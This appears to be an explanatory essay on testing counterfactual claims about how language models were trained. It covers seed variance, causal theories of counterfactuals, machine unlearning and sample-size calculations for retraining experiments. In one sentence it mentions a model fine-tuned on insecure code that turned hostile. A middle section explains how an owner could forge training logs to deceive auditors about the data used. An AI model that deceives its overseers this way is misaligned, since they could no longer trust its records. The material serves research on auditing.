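# Counterfactual claims about how an AI model was trained, and what retraining experiments can establish

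## Training runs and "what if" claims about them

A training-history counterfactual is a claim about how an AI model would behave if its training had differed in some stated way. Two examples are "Without the forum posts in its training data, this chatbot would not recommend home remedies" and "Had the company skipped the last stage of training, the model would refuse fewer requests." Developers make such claims when they trace a fault to its source. Safety policy also relies on them, since a company that filters dangerous material out of its training data assumes something about what the model would otherwise have learned.

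Claims about how a model would have turned out under different training are hard to check, because nobody can observe the resulting model without training it. Guesses have sometimes been wrong. For example, researchers who fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code were surprised to find that it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

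Pretraining, the first stage, starts from random weights and a very large body of text. For each token in the text, the training program computes how probable the model made it, given everything before it, and shifts the weights a little to make it more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that pretraining maximizes as the average over texts of log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where x₁, x₂, x₃ are the successive tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model handles an instruction as something to complete rather than carry out, so it may respond with more text of the same kind.

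Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers collect requests paired with good responses, and the program raises the probability of each response given its request. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and the program makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a second network trained on people's rankings of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or a program that checks the outcome, such as by running code the model wrote. "Fine-tuning" alone means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whoever does it.

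The stages build on one another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes each stage as starting from the saved weights of the one before. The model a stage begins from is called its starting model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a training run, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate weights along with the models. The 32-billion-weight model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text and another 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. That took about 47 days. Supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning took about nine more. The whole run took roughly 56 days on 1,024 GPUs (the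 processors used to train such models), which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Why two runs on the same data give different models

A training run is one execution of a training procedure with particular data, data order, initial weights and settings. Two runs with the same data and settings will still normally produce different models, because parts of the process are random. A random number generator sets the initial weights for pretraining. The program shuffles the data, so examples arrive in a different order and in different small groups (batches). Some procedures switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). In reinforcement learning, the model also samples its answers at random, and each update changes the model that produces the next answers, so the effects of chance compound. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that changing one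 item in such training can also change the data that come after it.

The seed is the number that fixes the software's random choices, but it does not fix randomness from the hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), following an earlier taxonomy by Chen and colleagues, separates software randomness from hardware randomness, which comes mainly from the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The order matters because computers round: in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1.

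One might expect such tiny differences to wash out. Each step of training works as follows:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch, computed at the old weights

The gradient is the direction in which the error on the batch rises fastest, so the program moves the weights the other way. A run that takes a slightly different first step computes its second gradient at slightly different weights, and its third at weights that differ more. The runs need not end with the same weights, because many settings of a large network's weights fit the data about equally well. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights can lead to a vastly different final model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying only the initial weights, or only the data order, gave nearly as much spread in the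 final error as varying both. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models differing in only one of these also write distinguishable text.

A developer who fixes the seed and makes the arithmetic run in a set order can often get the same model twice on the same machine. This helps with debugging, but the model is still only one of many that the procedure could have produced. Using the same seed on two datasets also does not hold chance constant, because leaving out even one example will usually reshuffle the rest.

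### The basic comparison

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as sampling. The dataset determines a probability distribution over finished models, and each training run draws one model from it.

Write S for the dataset and A(S) for the model that comes out when a developer runs the training procedure A on S. A(S) is random in the way that the roll of a die is. Write f for a function that turns a model into a number measuring the behavior in question, for instance the share of its answers that are wrong. If S′ is the altered dataset, a claim about what the alteration does to the behavior is a claim about

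E[f(A(S′))] − E[f(A(S))]

where E stands for the average over all the runs that could have happened. An estimand is the quantity that an experiment or an estimator aims to measure, and this difference is the basic estimand for training-history counterfactuals. A single run gives only a noisy reading of either half. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes each run's result as the expected value for its dataset plus a noise term that averages out to zero.

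In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a chat model to answer cooking questions. Its dataset S holds 10,000 question-answer pairs, 1,000 of them from an old web forum. The fine-tuned model sometimes gives unsafe advice about storing food, and the company suspects the forum pairs are the cause. It defines f as the share of unsafe answers to 200 fixed questions about food storage, makes S′ by deleting the forum pairs, and fine-tunes the same starting model three times on each dataset, with a new seed each time. The runs on S give 10%, 14% and 18% unsafe answers, an average of 14%. The runs on S′ give 5%, 8% and 11%, an average of 8%. The estimated difference is −6 percentage points.

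With only one run on each of S and S′, the company might have gotten 10% on S and 11% on S′, and concluded that the forum pairs helped slightly. Or it might have gotten 18% and 5%, and concluded that the deletion lowered the rate by 13 points. Even three runs on each leave considerable uncertainty. The standard deviation is 4 points for the runs on S and 3 for those on S′, so the standard error of the difference is √(4²/3 + 3²/3), or about 2.9 points, which is nearly half the estimated effect.

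An average can also hide a change the company would care about. If the runs on S′ had come out at 0%, 1% and 41%, their average would still be 14% and the estimated difference would be zero, but the deletion would have made a predictable product unpredictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues account for this by comparing whole distributions, using their variance or a measure of the distance between them. In a small regression task, they found a training example whose removal shifted the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread.

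### Three choices that complete a claim

"The forum pairs made the assistant unsafe" is still an incomplete claim. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the influence of training data exists only relative to three choices: the behavior measured, the change made to the data, and the training process that turns that change into a new model. In their experiments, a different choice could reorder the most influential examples even when they computed every effect exactly. The table below varies these choices in the cooking example. Its numbers are invented percentages of unsafe answers, and the first row repeats the comparison above.

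| Behavior | Change to the data | Training process | Runs on S | Runs after the change | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-storage advice | Remove the forum pairs | Fine-tune the starting model anew | 10, 14, 18 | 5, 8, 11 | −6 |
| Home-canning advice | Remove the forum pairs | Fine-tune the starting model anew | 20, 23, 26 | 30, 31, 35 | +9 |
| Food-storage advice | Replace the forum answers with corrected ones | Fine-tune the starting model anew | 10, 14, 18 | 3, 4, 5 | −10 |
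| Food-storage advice | Keep the forum pairs, add 1,000 corrected pairs | Fine-tune the starting model anew | 10, 14, 18 | 7, 9, 11 | −5 |
| Food-storage advice | Count each forum pair at half weight | Fine-tune the starting model anew | 10, 14, 18 | 9, 11, 13 | −3 |
| Food-storage advice | Remove the forum pairs | Continue training the finished model on the other 9,000 pairs | 10, 14, 18 | 10, 12, 14 | −2 |

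The verdict depends on which behavior is being asked about. The canning row describes the same six models as the first row but has the opposite verdict, because the forum's users were careless about leftovers but knew a lot about canning, and little else in S covers canning. The same problem arises less obviously when researchers measure a stand-in for the behavior that is easier to compute, such as the probability that the model gives to one particular answer. If that probability falls from 60% to 51%, the stand-in has changed a good deal, but an assistant that always gives its most probable answer will still give the same one.

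Removing the forum pairs compares them with nothing in their place, while replacing them compares them with good answers to the same questions. A company deciding whether to pay for corrections needs the second comparison. Removal also reduces the amount of training. With 9,000 pairs and the same number of passes through the data, the run makes a tenth fewer updates, so part of the six points may come from less training rather than from the forum pairs themselves.

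The last row differs from the first only in the process, so the two halves of the formula no longer share the same A. The finished model has already learned the forum's advice, and further training on the other pairs removes only part of it. Fine-tuning anew can also fall short. If the pretraining corpus contained the forum's pages, it does not remove what the starting model learned from them. To find out how an assistant with no exposure to the forum behaves, the company would have to repeat pretraining without those pages. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) has this problem with image generators. Its target is the model that results from training without a whole group of images, such as one artistic style, but for large models it uses retraining from a fixed pretrained model instead.

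The training process also includes the developers' decisions. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and used evaluations to decide which weights to keep from two parallel runs of an earlier stage. If the developers would have chosen other settings for S′, a faithful rerun has to include choosing the settings.

### Changing a prompt and changing the training

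A developer can also alter a model's behavior without training it, by changing the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes both kinds of change. The company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and its staff traced the habit to a reward signal in reinforcement learning that favored such metaphors. They removed the signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, so for Codex, the company's coding tool, they added an instruction to the prompt, which left GPT-5.5's weights unchanged.

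In the notation above, removing the reward signal changes S to S′, if S includes how answers are scored. Adding a prompt instruction leaves A(S) unchanged and changes the conditions under which f is measured, so its success is little evidence about training. Suppose the cooking company tells its assistant never to recommend leaving cooked food out overnight, and unsafe answers fall to 2%. The company has learned that the model follows the instruction, but not whether the forum pairs caused the bad advice, since the instruction might have worked just as well on a habit from pretraining.

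### Who needs the answers

The developer tracing a fault is in the best position to test a "what if" claim about training. OpenAI had the reward signals, the training data and the means to train again. It wanted to know what to change in its own procedure, and that goal almost settles two of the three choices.

Regulators mostly read claims that others have made. METR's *safety security framework*, an example of the policies AI companies use to manage severe risks, lists the filtering of training data among its safety mitigations. A company that relies on filtering implies that the unfiltered model would have been more dangerous, but quite possibly nobody has trained that model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also relies on an untested comparison. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, a company that demonstrates the safety of its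 largest model and applies similar mitigations to smaller models in the same family has few specific duties for the smaller ones. This approach assumes that a mitigation has much the same effect in a different training run on a different starting model. Outsiders need to know what went into the training to judge such claims. Under the Code, independent evaluators are to receive relevant training data among other information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

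Rights holders, such as authors, publishers and image archives, are interested in a different f, which measures how readily a model reproduces their work or style. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) discusses methods for linking outputs to training data, both as evidence in copyright cases and to enforce licences and opt-outs. For a novelist, the natural change to the data is to remove everything she wrote. Murata and colleagues point out that the effect of removing a group is generally not the sum of the effects of removing its members. The natural process is all of pretraining, which she cannot repeat, partly because companies rarely disclose their data. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) attributes that secrecy to competition, legal exposure and privacy.

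According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European law requires AI model providers to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must name, among other things, the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, though smaller companies may name fewer. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. A publisher may learn from this summary that its site was in the training set S, but the summary provides no evidence about E[f(A(S′))], the model's expected behavior if it had been trained without the site.

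## What makes a claim about a different training history true

Suppose a company trains a chat model on ten million web documents, including 100,000 abusive comment threads, and the model insults people. An engineer says, "Without the toxic data, this model would have been polite." She is talking about a model that nobody trained. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals and have long disagreed about what makes them true.

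The previous section interpreted claims like hers by averaging over all the runs that could have happened. But she was talking about *this* model, and she said it *would* have been polite, which is stronger than saying it probably would have been.

### Closest worlds and clean interventions

The best-known theory comes from Robert Stalnaker and from David Lewis, whose book *Counterfactuals* appeared in 1973. It ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone, by how much they resemble ours. In the rough version given in Alan Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, the claim that C would have happened given A is true if C holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds.

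For the engineer's sentence, A is the absence of the toxic threads. In the closest worlds where A holds, everything happens as it really did until shortly before training, when somebody deletes 100,000 files. A world where nobody is ever rude on the internet is much less like ours. Her sentence is true if the model comes out polite in those closest worlds.

Training runs that leave out the same documents can still differ in ways that matter. In one, the program shuffles the remaining documents with the old seed, which gives a completely new order. In another, the documents keep their old order and move up to close the gaps. In a third, the gaps stay open and some batches are a little smaller. Each run leads to different weights, and inspection cannot settle which one most resembles what really happened. If the model is polite in two of these runs and rude in the other, the claim that it would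 have been polite without those documents is false, unless there is a reason to rank the run with the rude model as less similar to the actual one.

Resemblance can also favor the wrong answer. In his draft book *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek imagines a coin that nobody tosses, connected to a machine that will destroy the world if the coin lands tails. A world where it lands heads resembles ours far more than a destroyed one does, so the theory seems to imply that the coin would land heads if tossed, although it could easily land tails. The rude chat model raises the same problem. A world where the retrained model is also rude, and the same customers complain, resembles ours more than a world of satisfied customers, but that is no reason to think the toxic threads were harmless. Lewis held that approximate similarity of later events counts for little or nothing. Hájek answers that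 it would have to count for exactly nothing, which badly distorts the ordinary meaning of "similar".

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) does not rely on a ranking of worlds. It treats a causal claim as a claim about what would happen under an intervention, which is roughly a change to one thing that affects the outcome only through that thing and is independent of other causes of the outcome. The engineer's sentence is then true if the model comes out polite when someone changes the data and nothing else that affects politeness. As in the previous section, any settings the developers would choose differently because of the new data are part of the effect.

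This rules out a simple comparison with a rival company's model as evidence. The rival may have filtered its data and ended up with a polite model, but a company that filters its data probably also puts more work into politeness in post-training, so the model's politeness can't be attributed to filtering alone.

Changing only the toxicity of the training data is hard. Deleting toxic documents also reduces the amount of training, and keeping that amount fixed means replacing them with something else.

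### What takes the place of the toxic data

*Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) discusses a condition called consistency. In the potential outcomes approach to causation, each person has one outcome for each treatment they might receive, and an effect is a difference between two of these outcomes. Consistency requires that the outcome a researcher observes in someone who got a treatment be the one the theory assigns to that person under that treatment. The condition fails if the name of the treatment covers several different treatments. On his web page, Hernán writes that he and others do not consider "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" a good scientific question. A person may be thin because of exercise, surgery, smoking or cancer, and these have very different effects on how long she lives. So there is no single answer to how long she would have lived had she not been obese.

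"Without the toxic data" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify what replaces the data. The company could replace the threads with nothing, with encyclopedia articles, with transcripts of patient customer service, or with the same threads after the insults are edited out. The chance of a polite model might be 60% with nothing, 75% with the articles and 95% with the transcripts (invented numbers). The transcripts do well partly because they teach politeness, not just because the rude threads are gone. It is also unclear which documents count as toxic. A keyword filter, for example, would also remove threads in which people describe the abuse they have received. Real filtering studies also have to choose replacement text, as a later section explains.

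*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* rejects the objection from the standpoint of structural causal models, which represent causes as variables that respond to one another. It treats manipulations as merely a convenient way to study nature and holds that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can intervene. Sex affects height, for example, although no experimenter assigns it. By the same reasoning, the toxic threads may have made the model ruder even if nobody can say what their absence would amount to.

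That seems right, and it may be enough for an engineer looking for a cause, but it does not give her a number. A manager deciding whether to pay for a filter wants to know how polite the next model will be, and that depends on what replaces the filtered data. The replacement is much easier to specify for training than for obesity, because a dataset is a set of files and the company can write down exactly what it removes and adds. The engineer need not specify a replacement if the model comes out about equally polite under every one that anyone would seriously consider, and the company can check this by training a few versions.

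### "Would" and chance

Suppose that the company has settled on the transcripts, and that 99% of the possible runs now give a polite model. On Hájek's view, it is still false that the model would have been polite, because the result is left to chance. His simplest case is an ordinary coin that nobody ever tosses. He argues that "If the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false, because the imagined toss may fix the chance of heads but nothing fixes the result.

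Hájek uses a biased coin to argue that a high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. His argument carries over to training runs. Assume that whatever has at least a 99% chance of happening would happen, and imagine 500 independent retraining runs, each with a 99% chance of producing a polite model. By the assumption, each run would produce a polite model, so all 500 would. But the chance of at least one rude model is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so by the same assumption there would be at least one, which is a contradiction. Raising the threshold to 99.99% does not help, because the argument can use more runs.

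Hájek has a second argument that applies even if training is not a matter of chance, because the seed and the order of the arithmetic determine the result. The sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false because we could be in Baghdad, and adding Naples, Venice and Florence to the list would not make it true. Similarly, "without the toxic data" leaves the seed open, so it amounts to "with seed 1, or seed 2, or seed 3" and so on. If even one seed gives a rude model, the engineer's sentence is false.

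Defenders of ordinary speech sometimes reply that context decides which possibilities count. On this view, "If I were to jump, I would come down" is true in a normal conversation because nobody is thinking about the minute quantum-mechanical chance that I would not. Hájek answers that the chance was there whether or not anyone attended to it. Whoever is right about jumping, the reply is much weaker for training runs, because the seeds that produce a rude model may be 1% of the total or 30%, and a company about to release a model has good reason to think about them.

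It is better to say, "Without the toxic data, the model would have had a 99% chance of being polite." Hájek's argument does not apply to this claim, because he grants that the imagined circumstances can fix a chance. The claim also fits Dorothy Edgington's view, which Hájek (2014) discusses, that how certain we are of a conditional is a matter of conditional probability. In the notation of the previous section, if f is 1 for a polite model and 0 for a rude one, then E[f(A(S′))] is the chance that training on S′ gives a polite model.

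However, the restatement only deals with the seed. Averaging over seeds makes sense because a random number generator makes them all equally likely. The possible replacements have no such probabilities, and averaging over encyclopedia articles and customer service transcripts would be arbitrary, so the engineer has to specify which replacement she means.

### The average model and this model

The restated sentence is about what training of this kind produces, and no longer about the company's actual model in particular. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026), a position paper on studying how models develop during training, separates two questions that researchers often treat as one. Some data attribution methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again. Others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that specific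 model. The answers can differ because data that arrive later in training have a larger influence.

A toy model makes this concrete. It has one weight, w, which is a rudeness score and starts at 0. It reads 50 comments, one at a time, and after each one it updates:

new w = 0.9 × old w + 0.1 × x

where x is 1 for an abusive comment and 0 for a civil one. (This is gradient descent on the squared error ½(w − x)², with a step size of 0.1.) Exactly one of the 50 comments is abusive. If it comes last, w ends at 0.1. If it comes first, the 49 civil comments after it shrink its contribution to 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, which is about 0.0006. Without it, w stays at 0 in any order.

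Averaged over all 50 positions in the training order, the abusive comment raises the model's rudeness by about 0.02. The increase is 0.1 if the comment came last and almost nothing if it came first. A company choosing data for its next model needs the average, since it does not yet know the order. Someone who wants to know why the model now on sale insulted a customer needs the effect for the order that was actually used. Biderman and colleagues say that comparing models across seeds amounts to declaring seed-specific details noise, but those details are part of the explanation for the insult.

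### Whether anyone can test the single-model question

A doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot go back and try the alternative on the same patient at the same moment, but a computer can repeat a training run. If the company saved the initial weights, the order of the data and the settings, and can reproduce the arithmetic, it can replay the run with the toxic threads left out of their batches and everything else unchanged. This produces one model, with no averaging. Other methods, described in the section on influence functions, estimate effects within a single actual run using less computation.

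The replay has two problems. First, the company could remove the threads by leaving gaps or by moving the later documents up, and the two replays may give different results. Second, tiny changes early in training can grow into large ones, so the replayed model may be polite because the threads are gone or because any change of that size would have altered the outcome. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *Prototype Language Models* about attribution methods, which can confuse the effect of an example with the noise of training. As a control, the company could replay the run several times, each time leaving out 100,000 civil documents instead. If those models are also polite, then removing the toxic threads in particular doesn't explain the politeness.

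Replaying an edited run still doesn't show what would have happened if the company had filtered its data in the first place, because the company might have started the run a day later with another seed. *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (Stefánsson 2017) defends the view that primitive facts, which nobody can observe, make counterfactuals true. Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* argues against this view. The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for claims about training. If Stefánsson is right, there is a fact about which model the company would have had, but no experiment gives access to it, since each new run shows only what that run produces. I suspect this is why researchers tend to avoid the question. Murata and colleagues, for example, state that they use "counterfactual" to compare models trained with and without a group of images, not to make a causal claim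 about an individual case.

A counterfactual question about a single model can be tested if it is about a specified change to a recorded training run, but not if it is about what model the company would have ended up with.

### What finished weights reveal about their history

An outsider usually has no record of the training run, and at best has the finished weights. Can she tell from the weights whether the model was trained on the toxic threads? Researchers have studied this question most in work on machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget some of its training data, for instance because a user has withdrawn consent.

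The standard definition of successful machine unlearning is a counterfactual about training history. Let U be the data to forget, S′ the dataset without U, and M a procedure that turns the trained model A(S) into an updated one. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning as exact when the updated model has the same probability distribution as A(S′), the model that results from training without U. Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close. Since the definition compares distributions, exactness is a property of the procedure M, not of a single updated model. An auditor would need to know what retraining would have produced, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining. The paper therefore calls such definitions generally not auditable and proposes a statistical test of independence instead.

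Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with an example and training without it can produce the same weights, so no one could tell from the weights whether the example was used.

A training log lists the weights before each step and the batch of data used in that step. To check a log, a verifier takes the weights at one step, recomputes the update from the listed batch, and compares the result with the next weights in the log. Different hardware rounds differently, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches, up to some tolerance ε.

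Suppose the owner wants to pretend that an example x* was never used. For each step whose batch contained x*, he looks for a batch without x* that gives almost the same update. He writes the substitute into the log and leaves the weights unchanged. Every step still passes the check. The log now describes a run that never used x* and ended at exactly the weights he already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

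Why should a substitute batch exist? Because an update is an average over the batch, and averages of many random examples tend to be close to one another. Let μ be the average update over the whole source of data, σ² the total variance of the update from a single example, and b the number of examples in a batch. Then

P(the batch's update is at least ε away from μ) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Two batches that are both within ε of μ are within 2ε of each other, so either can replace the other. As b grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero. Because there are finitely many steps and possible logs, the probability that every step has a substitute approaches 1. The paper's main theorem follows from this. If the owner can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data, then for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely different dataset can forge.

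Thudi and colleagues also tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They picked steps whose batch contained x*, drew random batches from the remaining images, and kept the batch whose update came closest to the logged weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the search to a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, it was still below 10⁻⁴. However, they tested only a sample of single steps, did not forge a full training run, and left language models to future work.

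The verifier checks each step starting from the weights in the log, so the small errors never add up. If the owner actually trained on the substitute batches from the beginning, the errors could build up and lead to different weights. So a forged log is a history that the verifier cannot refute at her tolerance, but training that way might not have produced the model. The theorem also assumes that both datasets come from the same source. That is plausible when the owner removes one example, but much less so when he removes every abusive thread, because he removes them for pulling the model in a direction that the other documents do not.

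Showing that a dataset could have produced the weights does not show that it would have. The owner found his substitute batches by searching for them, and random shuffling of S′ would almost never pick the same ones. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner could sample the data in a special way so that even the distribution of weights matched, but he would then be using a different training procedure. If the procedure A is fixed and includes ordinary shuffling, the chance that A(S′) is polite is as well defined as before. I think this is the right way to read their conclusion that unlearning makes sense only as a property of algorithms, and that one cannot blame a model's failures on particular training data without assumptions about the training process.

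Weights can still be good evidence. If the model recites a long comment word for word, it almost certainly trained on that comment or a copy of it. The possibility of a copy matters because, when a user asks the company to delete her comment, the company may truthfully reply that the same text is on another site. To verify a stronger claim, an auditor would have to check the training process. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would establish which data each step used. But an owner who knew which substitute data to use could train on it and pass the check, so the researchers add that the auditor would probably also need rules about where the data came from.

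## How much models differ when only chance differs

Models trained on the same data still differ, so the result of a retraining experiment means little until the researcher knows how large a difference chance alone can produce. She has to train several models on the same data with different seeds and compare the experiment's result with the spread among them.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. Its score on a Greek benchmark barely changed. They blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets, none of which helped. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions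 they had already written down.

### Where the randomness comes from

The initial weights are the first source of chance, even in fine-tuning, where almost all of them come from the starting model but developers often add a few new ones. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, some of which start at random.

The second source of randomness is the order of the data. Pretraining programs usually join documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length sequences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used a program that shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed therefore changes the sequences themselves, because the cuts fall in different places and different documents end up side by side.

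Hardware is the third source of variation, since the seed does not control how GPUs round results. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, split their runs across four types of Nvidia chip. They used the same software container on all of them, which keeps the software versions the same, but different chips can still round differently. Most studies of seeds do not measure the effect of hardware separately, so the spread they report already includes any variation from hardware.

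Once the data change, a shared seed keeps the initial weights the same but very little else. Besides the reshuffling described in the first section, deleting one document in pretraining shifts every later point where the text is cut into training sequences. Dropout, if used, may switch off the same parts of the network at step 50, but the model will be reading a different example.

An older experiment suggests that sharing the initial weights helps little. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model with 340 million weights, on four text classification tasks. They used every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders on three of the tasks, and 15 of each on the fourth, for 2,100 runs in all. Only a new final layer, 0.0006% of the model, started from random weights. On a paraphrase recognition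 task scored from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across runs was 0.061. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initial weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Fixing either source of chance left nearly all the spread, so two runs that share a seed but not a dataset can differ almost as much as two runs with different seeds.

On the three smaller datasets, some runs did about as well as always giving the most common answer. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs reached 77.3% accuracy, while two earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. A researcher who tries many seeds for a new method and compares the best one with a single run of the old method can find an improvement where none exists.

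### Fifty pretraining runs

Pretraining is far more expensive to repeat. Van der Wal and colleagues extended Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate weights are public. They trained nine models with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including the originals, that makes ten runs per size and 50 in all. Every run used the same code, settings and 300-billion-token collection of English text.

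Most results were stable across seeds. Larger models beat smaller ones on multiple-choice tests, except on the hardest, where all of them scored no better than guessing. Accuracy varied little, and the models began to improve at about the same time, around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each model with those of its sibling trained on seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

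κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ was around 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance 25% of the time, and a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore give different answers to three questions in eight. These models are small and often wrong. Better models would presumably agree more, at least partly because two models that both answer a question correctly give the same answer. Even so, a claim that some document changed the model's answer to a particular question needs a much stricter test than a claim about overall accuracy.

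Two of the 50 runs went wrong. The researchers looked for runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on the four tests where every model beat guessing. They found only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. In both runs, training error had spiked and accuracy had suddenly dropped.

To find when the trouble began, the researchers computed statistics of the weights at every saved point in training, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a model that sorts these points into five states. The healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers fell back to earlier states, and they diverged from the other runs long before their test scores fell. But the method is not a useful early warning, because it needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably.

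It is hard to predict how much larger models would vary. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier, but two of the ten at the largest size, 410 million weights, were. Even without those two, the time at which runs left the first state varied much more at this size than at the smaller ones. Olmo 3, the model described in the first section, has 78 times as many weights as the largest of these models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier suite of ten seeds at 7 billion weights, but its intermediate models are not public.

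### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains n models on dataset S and n on the altered dataset S′, and the results within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). By the usual convention, she calls a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. If the true effect is δ and she wants a 90% chance of detecting it, δ has to lie another 1.28 standard errors above that threshold. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 1.28) × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs in each group:

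n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² / δ²

The results from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. By the formula, they would need about 11 runs per group to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Their budget did not cover either. The cooking company in the first section, with an effect of 6 points and standard deviations of 4 and 3, would need about eight runs on each dataset instead of three.

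Because δ is squared, the number of runs needed quickly becomes impractical as effects get smaller. With σ at 4.4, detecting an effect of a tenth of a point would take about 41,000 runs per group. This is why noise makes it so hard to measure the effect of a single training example (see the section on influence functions).

The calculation also requires σ, which can't be estimated precisely from three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The table applies the formula to both ends of that interval and to their estimate.

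| True effect | Runs per group if σ = 2.3 | If σ = 4.4 | If σ = 27.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 points | 3 | 11 | 406 |
| 3.2 points | 11 | 40 | 1,574 |
| 1 point | 112 | 407 | 16,110 |

The top of the interval is implausible for a score between 0 and 100 that came out at 76, 69 and 76, but σ could still be well above 4.4. The interval also assumes a bell-shaped distribution, whereas Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that most runs land near 76 and perhaps one in three fails and lands about eight points lower. Three runs are too few to confirm that or rule it out.

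The benchmark's 1,000 questions give a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Adding questions would reduce that error but not the variation between training runs, which was about twice as large.

Noise weakens findings of no effect just as much. The same researchers rated their training examples by how well the reasoning was structured, then trained one model on the best 15,607 and another on 15,607 random ones. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, and the researchers concluded that data selection does nothing. But each score appears to come from a single run, and with σ at 4.4, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 6.2 points. The result is compatible with selection helping by 12 points or hurting by 11.

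### Averages and single behaviors

Average scores over many tests usually vary less than scores on single tests, because independent errors partly cancel. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three versions of a model with 1.6 billion weights. The standard deviation across the three was as high as 0.9 points on single tests, but 0.1 on the average of ten tests. If the errors on the ten tests were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.16, given the figures for the individual tests, so cancellation is enough to explain the drop.

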